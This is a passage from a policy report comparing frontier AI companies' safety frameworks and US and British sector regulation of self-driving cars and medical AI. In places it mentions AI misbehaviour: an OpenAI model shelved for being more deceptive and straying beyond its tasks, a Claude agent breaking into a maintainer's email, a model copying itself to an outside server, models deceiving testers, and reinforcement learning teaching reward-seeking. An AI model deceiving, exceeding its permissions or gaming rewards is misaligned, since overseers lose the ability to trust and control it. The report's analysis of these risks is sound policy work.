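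They still worried that a Risk Report that admits to a high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect as a clear promise. Breaking such a promise to release a model would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and pausing to keep it would have been a convincing signal that the danger was real. They also worried that other companies might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own frameworks without adding any new reporting, and that if the problem can be solved only collectively, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. In his November essay, Amodei partly addresses this last point by proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole.

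Trust in Anthropic has not fully recovered. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on the company's risk-taking the day before its shares began trading in November. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the company's prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did, and that its business plan relies on AI that improves AI. He was partly wrong about the first point, since the delay and the 14-day wait came a month later. His second point describes a pressure that will grow now that the company has public shareholders.

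### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For AI that improves itself, one sign of the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is a much higher threshold than the doubling that Anthropic uses.

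Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Its approach to models that might resist human control is more exploratory.

| | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
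| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and trust too | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
| May a rival's conduct weaken safeguards? | Yes; the strictest measures are only recommendations to the industry | Yes, on stated conditions | Yes; adoption may depend on what others do |

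All three companies leave the decision to their own people, and none promises to hold its position regardless of what competitors do. OpenAI's clause is the most specific. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. In an earlier revision, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote more loosely that its use of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

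All three companies made their strictest safeguards conditional, but only Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around the condition. Anthropic is also the only one without a threshold for cyberattacks.

### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within its assigned tasks.

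This is good evidence that a company's internal standards can stop a release. OpenAI had a finished product, a release date and strong competitors, and the payoff table predicts that a company in that position will release anyway. The failings also matter for long-term risk, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is an early, mild form of one that escapes control.

The decision has limits as a precedent. OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and could have reached a different verdict without breaking any law. It also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay lasted weeks rather than years. Self-governance would face a much harder test if a model could not be fixed at any reasonable cost. Safety and commercial interest may also have favored the same decision here, since companies do not want to pay for an agent that lies about its work,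 but the two will not always align.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar meeting, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, the best-known outside attempt to compare companies' overall safety efforts. In its Summer 2026 edition, seven graders assessed nine companies.

The institute's staff collect evidence on several dozen indicators from public documents and an optional company questionnaire. Independent experts review the evidence and give each company a letter grade from A to F in each area, with reasons, and the institute averages the grades. The areas have included risk assessment, present harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and existential safety. Existential safety covers whether a company trying to build AI at or above human level has a credible plan for keeping it under control.

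In both 2025 editions of the index, no company scored higher than a D in existential safety, including companies that did fairly well in other areas. Anthropic led the overall ranking with only a C+. The weaker results on existential safety are believable, because a framework can describe careful tests for weapons knowledge while offering little on how to control a system more capable than its makers.

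The grades are less exact than they look. With a panel this small, one strict or lenient grader can move a company's average. The graders rely mostly on what companies publish, so the index has the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments: a careless company that writes well can outscore a careful one that publishes little. The existential safety grade also combines the quality of a company's plan with the danger of its project, and experts who agree on the facts may weigh these differently. The institute chooses the indicators and the graders while campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. Although the graders are independent of the institute, a company with a poor grade can easily dismiss the result as advocacy.

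Even so, the index assesses whether companies' safety goals are adequate, which their own frameworks mostly leave out. Anthropic can truthfully report that it has met every goal on its Roadmap without showing that those goals are enough.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would rise over time and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

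The idea resembles Anthropic's original if-then design, but with one threshold for the whole industry instead of one for each company. If everyone joined and kept to it, neither company in the payoff table would have to fear being the only one to wait. Companies would all need to measure capabilities in the same way, though, and the RSP's thresholds had proved hard to interpret even within one company.

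OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If the correct next words receive an average probability of one in eight (strictly, a geometric average), the perplexity is 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would be a floor that no model may go below without approval. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, gives a single number and has tracked general ability fairly well for years.

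Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. A model may become far better at writing software or running a long project without getting much better at guessing the next word. He also thought a company could easily game the measure, for example by adjusting a finished model so that it predicts ordinary text badly but keeps its other skills.

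He also objected that companies would stay under such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, because gains from it would barely count. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. That could make the problem worse, since the model may learn to get the rewards instead of doing what its developers wanted.

Kaplan's figures are also evidence against the obvious alternative of limiting computing power. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods. A cap high enough to permit those models would also permit more capable ones trained with the same computing power and better methods.

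## US advice to rely on existing regulators, and the case of self-driving cars

In October 2016, three months before the Asilomar meeting, the White House published advice on AI that US governments of both parties have largely followed since. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommended that the agencies in charge of cars, aircraft and other products adapt their own rules as AI entered those products. It did not recommend a new AI regulator or a general AI law. The council coordinates science policy across the federal government. The subcommittee that wrote the report included officials from 20 departments and agencies, who could recommend changes but not order them.

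When AI enters a regulated product, the report advises officials to ask first whether existing rules cover the risk, and to adapt the rules if they don't. Officials should count the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds, and should look for cheaper alternatives when a rule would slow down a useful product. Agencies would also need their own technical experts, including at senior level.

The White House had asked for public comments and received 161. Commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI "would be inadvisable at this time". This is weak evidence of what the public wanted, because people with a stake in AI are the most likely to answer such a request.

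### The judgement on superintelligence

The council's technology committee concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It used "general AI" to mean a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks.

One reason was that the committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The report's covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years. Earlier forecasters had been far too optimistic. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

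The other reason was that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on more distant ones.

This second argument also depends on the forecast, though less obviously than the first. It is partly right even if the forecast is wrong, because good computer security helps against both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself. But anyone who expected dangerous systems soon would also want measures that ordinary products never need, such as tests for self-copying during training and an official with the power to halt the training. Those measures can wait only if the systems are far off.

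The forecast was also less certain than the covering letter implied. The National Science and Technology Council itself cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers surveyed thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after the letter's 20-year period ends.

The officials did want early warning, and had asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was approaching. The answers included a single method that could do what had previously needed several, and a system that learned to translate English into Spanish and could apply that skill to Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Ordinary chatbots now do all of this. The report recommended that the subcommittee track such milestones and brief senior officials, and warned that tracking would get harder if competition made companies more secretive. However, it did not tie any policy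 changes to these milestones, whereas companies' later safety frameworks attach safeguards to capability thresholds.

### Later federal advisers

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its final report, in March 2021, took general AI more seriously than the 2016 report had. It said that some advances "could lead to inflection points or leaps in capabilities" and might require new policies to keep systems aligned with human goals. But the commission was mainly concerned about competition with China. It recommended monitoring progress and investing, and did not propose a regulator for general-purpose models. The commission was temporary and closed in October 2021, after Congress had written several of its recommendations into defence legislation.

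The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress also established, began work in 2022. Its vice-chair was James Manyika, the Google executive who later co-wrote the post explaining why Google dropped its weapons pledge. In its first report, in May 2023, the committee urged agencies and companies to use a voluntary risk-management framework from the government's standards institute. It later recommended a system for reporting harmful AI incidents, similar to those in other industries. Most of its work concerned AI already in use.

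President Biden went further than these advisers in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, whatever the models were for. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month the Department of Homeland Security also dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including those on an AI safety board where Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had sat. The National AI Advisory Committee was created under a statute, but its first members' three-year terms ended in 2025, and it played little visible part in policy under the new administration.

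US advice to rely on existing regulators continued after the advisers who first gave it had left. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that "use-case and sector-specific regulation best allows adoption", with existing frameworks updated where the technology required it, according to MeriTalk. The 2016 report had reached a similar conclusion but put more emphasis on protecting the public while AI products matured.

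### Fifteen points for self-driving cars, then twelve

The 2016 report used self-driving cars as its example. Human drivers in the United States caused roughly one death for every 100 million miles travelled, and it is hard to show that a machine does as well. If automated cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of their completing *m* hundred million miles without a death would be about e^(−*m*), which is 37% for 100 million miles and 5% for 300 million. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars were no worse than human drivers.

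Minor crashes and near misses are much more common than deaths, so data on them can reveal a problem far sooner. But in 2016 the car industry had no national system for collecting such data, though commercial aviation did. The report recommended that the Department of Transportation work with industry on sharing more data.

The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had published its first guidance a few weeks earlier. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) asked each company for a safety assessment covering 15 areas:

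- **Design and testing:** system safety, cybersecurity, protection of people in a crash, and methods of validation.
- **Driving:** the conditions in which the system is meant to work, how it detects and responds to objects and events, how it reaches a safe state if something fails, and what it does after a crash.
- **People:** displays and controls, consumer education, privacy, and ethical considerations.
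- **Records and law:** data recording and sharing, registration and certification, and compliance with federal, state and local laws.

For each area, a named company official would tick "meets", "does not meet" or "not applicable" and sign. NHTSA wanted the assessment at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads, and another after any significant update.

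None of this was mandatory, and a company that ticked "does not meet" could still proceed. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no regulator approves each model before sale. Those standards did not cover how well software drives, so a self-driving car of conventional design faced no specific federal barrier. NHTSA's main power was to order a recall later if a vehicle had a defect that posed an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covered the defect.

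A year later the Trump administration replaced the policy with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which described itself as "a nonregulatory approach". It had 12 safety elements and left out privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification. It recommended that companies publish their self-assessments, but the US Department of Transportation said they did not need to wait before testing or deploying their systems. The law firm Honigman's *U.S. Department of Transportation Automated Driving System Guidance* noted that the NHTSA document had no compliance requirements or means of enforcement. Up to this point, the sector approach had produced something close to a company pledge on topics chosen by the government.

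### Crash reports become compulsory

In June 2021 NHTSA changed course without a new law. Existing legislation let the agency require any person to file reports, and it used that power in *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to demand crash reports. The agency served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

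The order covered automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. Companies had one day to report a crash that met certain criteria, such as a death, an injury needing hospital treatment or an inflated air bag. They reported other crashes involving automated driving systems monthly.

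NHTSA drafted the order to rule out the easier excuses for not reporting a crash. A car counted as involved if someone merely alleged that its braking or steering had contributed to a collision between others. A company had notice of a crash as soon as it heard about it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it had not checked the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report could cost the company $22,992 per violation per day, up to about $115 million for a related series of violations.

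### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

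Cruise filed the reports that NHTSA's order required, but left out the dragging, which its staff knew about. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide.

In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay put after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few individual drivers would ever experience such a crash, but it would happen repeatedly across a growing fleet running the same software. A recall corrects the software in every car and creates a public record of the defect and its remedy.

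The reporting order made Cruise's omission an offence. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Under the 2017 guidance, Cruise would have had no comparable duty to report the crash. By contrast, nobody had the power to rule on the British parliamentarians' complaint that Google had broken its Seoul commitments.

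Still, California stopped Cruise's cars under its power to license operators, which NHTSA, the federal regulator, lacks. The federal reporting system also failed at first, because it relied on Cruise to describe its own crash. The fines were trivial for a business in which General Motors had invested billions of dollars. Losing permits and trust hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

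### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Minor crashes of automated driving systems now generally have to be reported only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, with exceptions such as crashes involving no other vehicle. A driver-assistance crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed away. The maximum fine is now about $139 million for a related series of violations.

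The amendment reduces paperwork without weakening oversight much. Companies no longer have to report the same crash twice or file a monthly report when nothing has happened. The four extra days to report a crash could matter if a dangerous fault is spreading through a fleet, but companies also have less excuse for an incomplete first report.

The amendment left a larger weakness in place. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. If one operator reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in one million, the first has four times as many reports but only a fifth of the crash rate. The federal data alone would not show that difference in rates. Companies whose cars transmit more data also learn of more crashes, so careful monitoring can make a company look worse.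 Investigators can use the data to find problems, but not to determine whether automated cars are safer than human drivers.

### The rules in 2026

Ten years after the first guidance, the United States still has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive. NHTSA now intends to write one, identifying "behavioral competencies", meaning things a car must be able to do, and objective tests for them. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency is starting with a request for comments and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

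The immediate cause was a run of incidents. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of cars and suspended motorway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and self-driving cars had got in the way of emergency crews. NHTSA had identified two of these problems a decade earlier. In its 2016 policy, it said automated cars should be able to handle emergency vehicles and temporary construction zones, but it only asked companies to consider them.

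At the same time, the agency is removing rules that assume a human driver. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, though they would still have to meet the same braking performance requirements. The proposal is close to the 2016 report's advice to adapt existing rules, and it would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, which the company wants to deploy without manual controls.

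The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September 2026, lists the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency" among its objectives. But the strategy is guidance and creates no binding obligations, as Fischer (2026) points out in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026), a House committee left a proposed federal framework for automated vehicles out of its transport bill. The bill does cover automated trucks, but would have manufacturers make their own case for a truck's safety rather than meet a federal standard.

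### What a sector regulator can reach

The record on cars supports sector rules in several ways. Road safety officials did not need to debate what harm meant, because a crash is harmful whoever is driving. They had investigators and decades of experience with defects. Above all, they had powers broad enough to cover a technology that the lawmakers who passed the original vehicle safety act in 1966 could not have foreseen. Their power over defects covered Cruise's software, although no standard mentioned it, and their reporting order covered crashes that companies learned of ten or more days after receiving it. Writing a driving standard has been much slower, partly because NHTSA chose guidance for so long.

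These powers apply only when a vehicle is involved. If a general-purpose model copied itself to an outside server during a test in its developer's offices, NHTSA would have no crash to investigate. No other sector agency would be responsible for the model either, as with the Claude agent that broke into a maintainer's email.

The remedies would not transfer easily either. Cruise knew where its 950 cars were and could update them all, but a developer could not recall a model that had copied itself to computers the developer could not find. NHTSA cites a 1977 court ruling that the purpose of the vehicle safety act is to prevent serious injuries before they occur. In practice, however, regulators learned more about automated cars through accidents that each hurt a few people at most, and loss of control of an AI system might not allow them to learn that way.

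Supporters of the sector approach can answer that a single AI agency would know less about roads than NHTSA and less about clinics than the Food and Drug Administration. This is a good reason to keep the existing regulators, but it doesn't justify leaving the developers of frontier models without a regulator, because supervising them would take nothing away from the agencies that oversee particular uses.

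### Britain's five principles

Britain made the same basic choice in a March 2023 policy paper, but tried to make its regulators more consistent. The government gave them five shared principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Each regulator would interpret these for its own field. Under contestability and redress, for instance, the financial regulator might ask how a rejected borrower can challenge an automated decision, and the medicines regulator how a patient can challenge a diagnosis.

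The government did not put the principles into law, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation. The principles gave regulators no new powers. In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI. It also conceded that every country would need legislation once the risks were better understood, and that the most capable general-purpose models might need binding rules.

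Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system in which the government must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it can legally drive itself on the road. The system's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The United States has no federal equivalent. The British Act shows that sector regulation can be much stricter than NHTSA's record suggests if a legislature provides the powers.

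General-purpose models have no such law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no bill followed. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law. Despite his warning in November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in December. For now, the AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

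## The US Food and Drug Administration and its advisers on medical AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unlike the US road safety agency, can keep many AI products off the market until it authorizes them. It also has a standing committee of outside experts on digital health, so advisers in medicine can make recommendations directly to a regulator with legal power.

### Three routes to market

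A device's route to market depends on how risky it is and whether something similar is already on sale. Most makers use the 510(k) route and show that their device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If a device has no equivalent and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route and must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Later makers can then claim equivalence to that device. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for the highest-risk devices and usually requires clinical trials.

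By July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list (96%) had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, objects that this route lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. If one product reached the market on a thin study, a second company can compare its product with the first, and a third company can cite the second product. Rules for a particular type of device can prevent this. The fracture-detection rule, for example, requires each company to test its own software with clinicians.

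### Retraining a device that is already on sale

A significant change to a device normally needs a new application. This rule suits devices that rarely change, such as scalpels, better than image-reading models, which their makers may want to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls the plan the standout innovation of the FDA's system because it sets out in advance which changes are acceptable and which conditions trigger a new review.

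In the invented wrist X-ray example, the tool's maker keeps 1,000 test images that it never uses for training, 200 of which show a fracture. The authorised version finds 184 of the fractures and wrongly marks 80 of the 800 healthy wrists. Under the plan, the maker may retrain the model on new wrist images and release the new version if it still finds at least 184 fractures and wrongly marks no more than 88 healthy wrists.

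In spring, a retrained version finds 188 fractures with 76 false alarms, and the maker releases it without asking anyone. The autumn version finds 194 fractures but raises 120 false alarms. Some doctors might prefer it because it catches ten more fractures than the authorised version, even though it raises 40 more false alarms. But it is outside the limits, so the maker has to retrain it again or apply to the FDA.

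| Change | Can the maker use the plan? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on more wrist X-rays, with results inside the limits | Yes |
| The same retraining, with too many false alarms | No |
| Support for a new scanner that the plan names, after the agreed tests | Yes |
| Finding hip fractures as well | No, this is a new use |
| Giving results to patients with no doctor involved | No, the use and the user are both new |
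| Raising the limit on false alarms | No, the FDA has to agree to a changed plan |

The last row shows the main difference from a company's safety framework. Anthropic could narrow its own security standard in the same month it first applied the standard, but a device maker cannot change its limits when a new version is about to fail to meet them.

### Few trials on patients

In September 2026 the FDA's list had 1,614 AI devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). A government spokesperson confirmed to MedTech Dive that none of them uses generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. A few generative tools, including two that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports, have "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit sale.

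There is little public evidence that the authorised devices help patients. Lunde searched a trial registry and the medical literature for all 1,357 devices cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which collects new data under a plan set beforehand. Researchers had tested just three for effects on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

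An earlier paper, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Study details were available for only 368 of them, and six of those studies were randomised trials. Only 31 devices came with any demographic information about the people tested, so hospitals could not tell whether the test patients for the other devices resembled their own.

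These figures do not show that the devices fail. Public records can omit tests that the FDA has seen, and software that measures the width of a tumour does not need a trial on death rates. The gap matters more for a tool marketed as getting patients treated sooner, because accuracy on old images cannot show that patients do better as a result.

Checks after authorisation are weaker still. The FDA can order recalls and withdraw its authorisation, but Rost notes that it relies heavily on manufacturers to report their own problems and has lost about 15% of its workforce. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), makers later recalled 5.8% of those 691 devices, or about 40. A recall is a sign that the first review missed a problem that someone later noticed. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure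 their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

### The Digital Health Advisory Committee

The FDA set up its Digital Health Advisory Committee in 2023, according to Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025). Its members include technical and medical experts and representatives of industry and consumers. Federal law generally bars members who serve as government advisers from matters in which they have a financial interest, unless the agency grants a waiver. An official reads out a conflict-of-interest statement at the meetings, and anyone may watch or send comments. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025), the committee provides "advice and recommendations", which the agency is free to reject.

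The committee first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI in devices. FDA staff asked what they should know about such a device before authorising it, which new risks needed controls, and how to monitor it once it was in use. One question was about devices that send queries to a consumer AI service that is not a medical device. For example, a hospital tool might pass a patient's notes to a commercial model and return a summary. The model's owner could change the model at any time, and the toolmaker might know little about its training data.

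The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records the committee's advice that makers should report how often a device's output contains made-up facts, how consistent its answers are and how serious its errors can be. Makers should also state whether a person is supposed to check the output, and propose a monitoring plan before authorisation, especially when they know little about the underlying model. Members also suggested a limited release before a wider one, and automated audits to detect when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

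The committee offered less guidance on models whose owners disclose little. It encouraged makers to find out what they could, reduce the remaining uncertainty and develop new tools for evaluating such models, which describes the problem well but doesn't solve it.

### A chatbot that treats depression

For the November 2025 meeting, FDA staff described a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. It would hold conversations like those with a human therapist. The example patient had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software. Staff then loosened the restrictions step by step. They asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, then letting it diagnose depression by itself, then offering it for several conditions to anyone who felt sad, and finally offering it to children and adolescents.

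The committee saw benefits, especially for people in rural areas with few therapists. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee's advice for the prescription version included a full examination by a clinician first, a plan in case symptoms got worse, a single button for reaching help, and clear notice that the therapist was not human. Members were more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate or severe depression. For the versions without a clinician, they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, perhaps showing that the chatbot did as well alone as with human involvement. For children, they wanted large trials run by specialists and a design for each age group.

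Therapy chatbots can be tested in randomised trials. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the meeting about Therabot, a chatbot his team trained on expert-written material after early models trained on support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective answers. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that Therabot users in a randomised trial showed strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

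Speakers in the sixteen public presentations took different positions. A psychologist from the company Slingshot AI argued that well-designed wellness chatbots were low-risk and did not need heavy new rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a chatbot's warnings. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen worried that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself against claims from patients it had harmed.

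### What the FDA did with the advice

On 18 August 2026, 21 months after the first meeting, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes a proposed two-axis scale that rates software by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting with no supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. In 2025 the committee had asked for a common way to describe a device's impact and autonomy, citing the levels used for self-driving cars. The similarity suggests that the committee's advice influenced the proposal, although the scale also resembles an existing international standard for managing device risks.

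The FDA is also considering testing these devices roughly as medical schools test doctors. A device would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for instance by running it in a hospital where staff do not act on its output. These tests would not cover every possible conversation, because nobody can test them all.

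The FDA suggests that developers of general-purpose models could voluntarily send it confidential files to address the problem of the hidden model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device's maker would still have to prove that its product was safe and effective. The FDA would have a way to get information directly from frontier developers, but they could decline to provide it.

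The most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Something like this may be unavoidable for software whose behaviour can drift without anyone deliberately changing it, and a change control plan does not fully address such drift. But it would make an agency with fewer staff rely more on monitoring after sale, which has a weaker record than review before sale. Abrams had told the committee that the FDA should deal with drift before authorisation. Lenz points out that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, and that the FDA's device centre has been reluctant to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for monitoring.

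None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the agency has the necessary authority. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's priorities for guidance in fiscal year 2027. Any guidance on generative AI devices will therefore come at least two years after the committee first gave its advice, and it will not be binding.

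### Looser rules at the edges

The FDA has meanwhile made it easier to offer some products without its review. It has widened the range of digital tools that count as wellness products. It has also started a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot could produce evidence the FDA badly needs, but it also lets an AI therapist reach patients before the kind of review the committee had discussed.

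Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not changed how it regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. The agency's refusal in April 2026 to exempt four types of radiology software fits her account. The loosening has mostly affected which products need review.

### Health advice from products that are not devices

A company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression would need the FDA's authorisation. The developer of a general chatbot makes no such claim, so it needs no authorisation, even if millions of people tell the chatbot about weeks of low mood and ask what to do. At the 2025 meeting William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of the users of large language models reported using one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be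 therapists.

The committee could do little about this, because its chair had opened the meeting by limiting discussion to medical devices. The patient group Generation Patient wants the FDA to regulate AI companions even if companies don't market them for health. Business groups want to keep the current boundary on what the FDA regulates. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency not to treat tools outside the legal definition of a device as devices.

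Strict review can also push companies across that boundary. Levy Friedman said that most generative AI tools in healthcare were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work, because nobody wanted to go through review first. As a result, a carefully tested depression chatbot may wait years for permission while people confide in general chatbots that no medical regulator has examined.

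Other dangers arise before anyone claims a medical use for a model. A developer that finds during training that its model deceives testers has no duty to tell the FDA, and the FDA might never learn of the deception even if another company later builds a device on that model. A review of the device, however thorough, would also come too late to prevent a loss of control during training.

### The case for a narrow mandate

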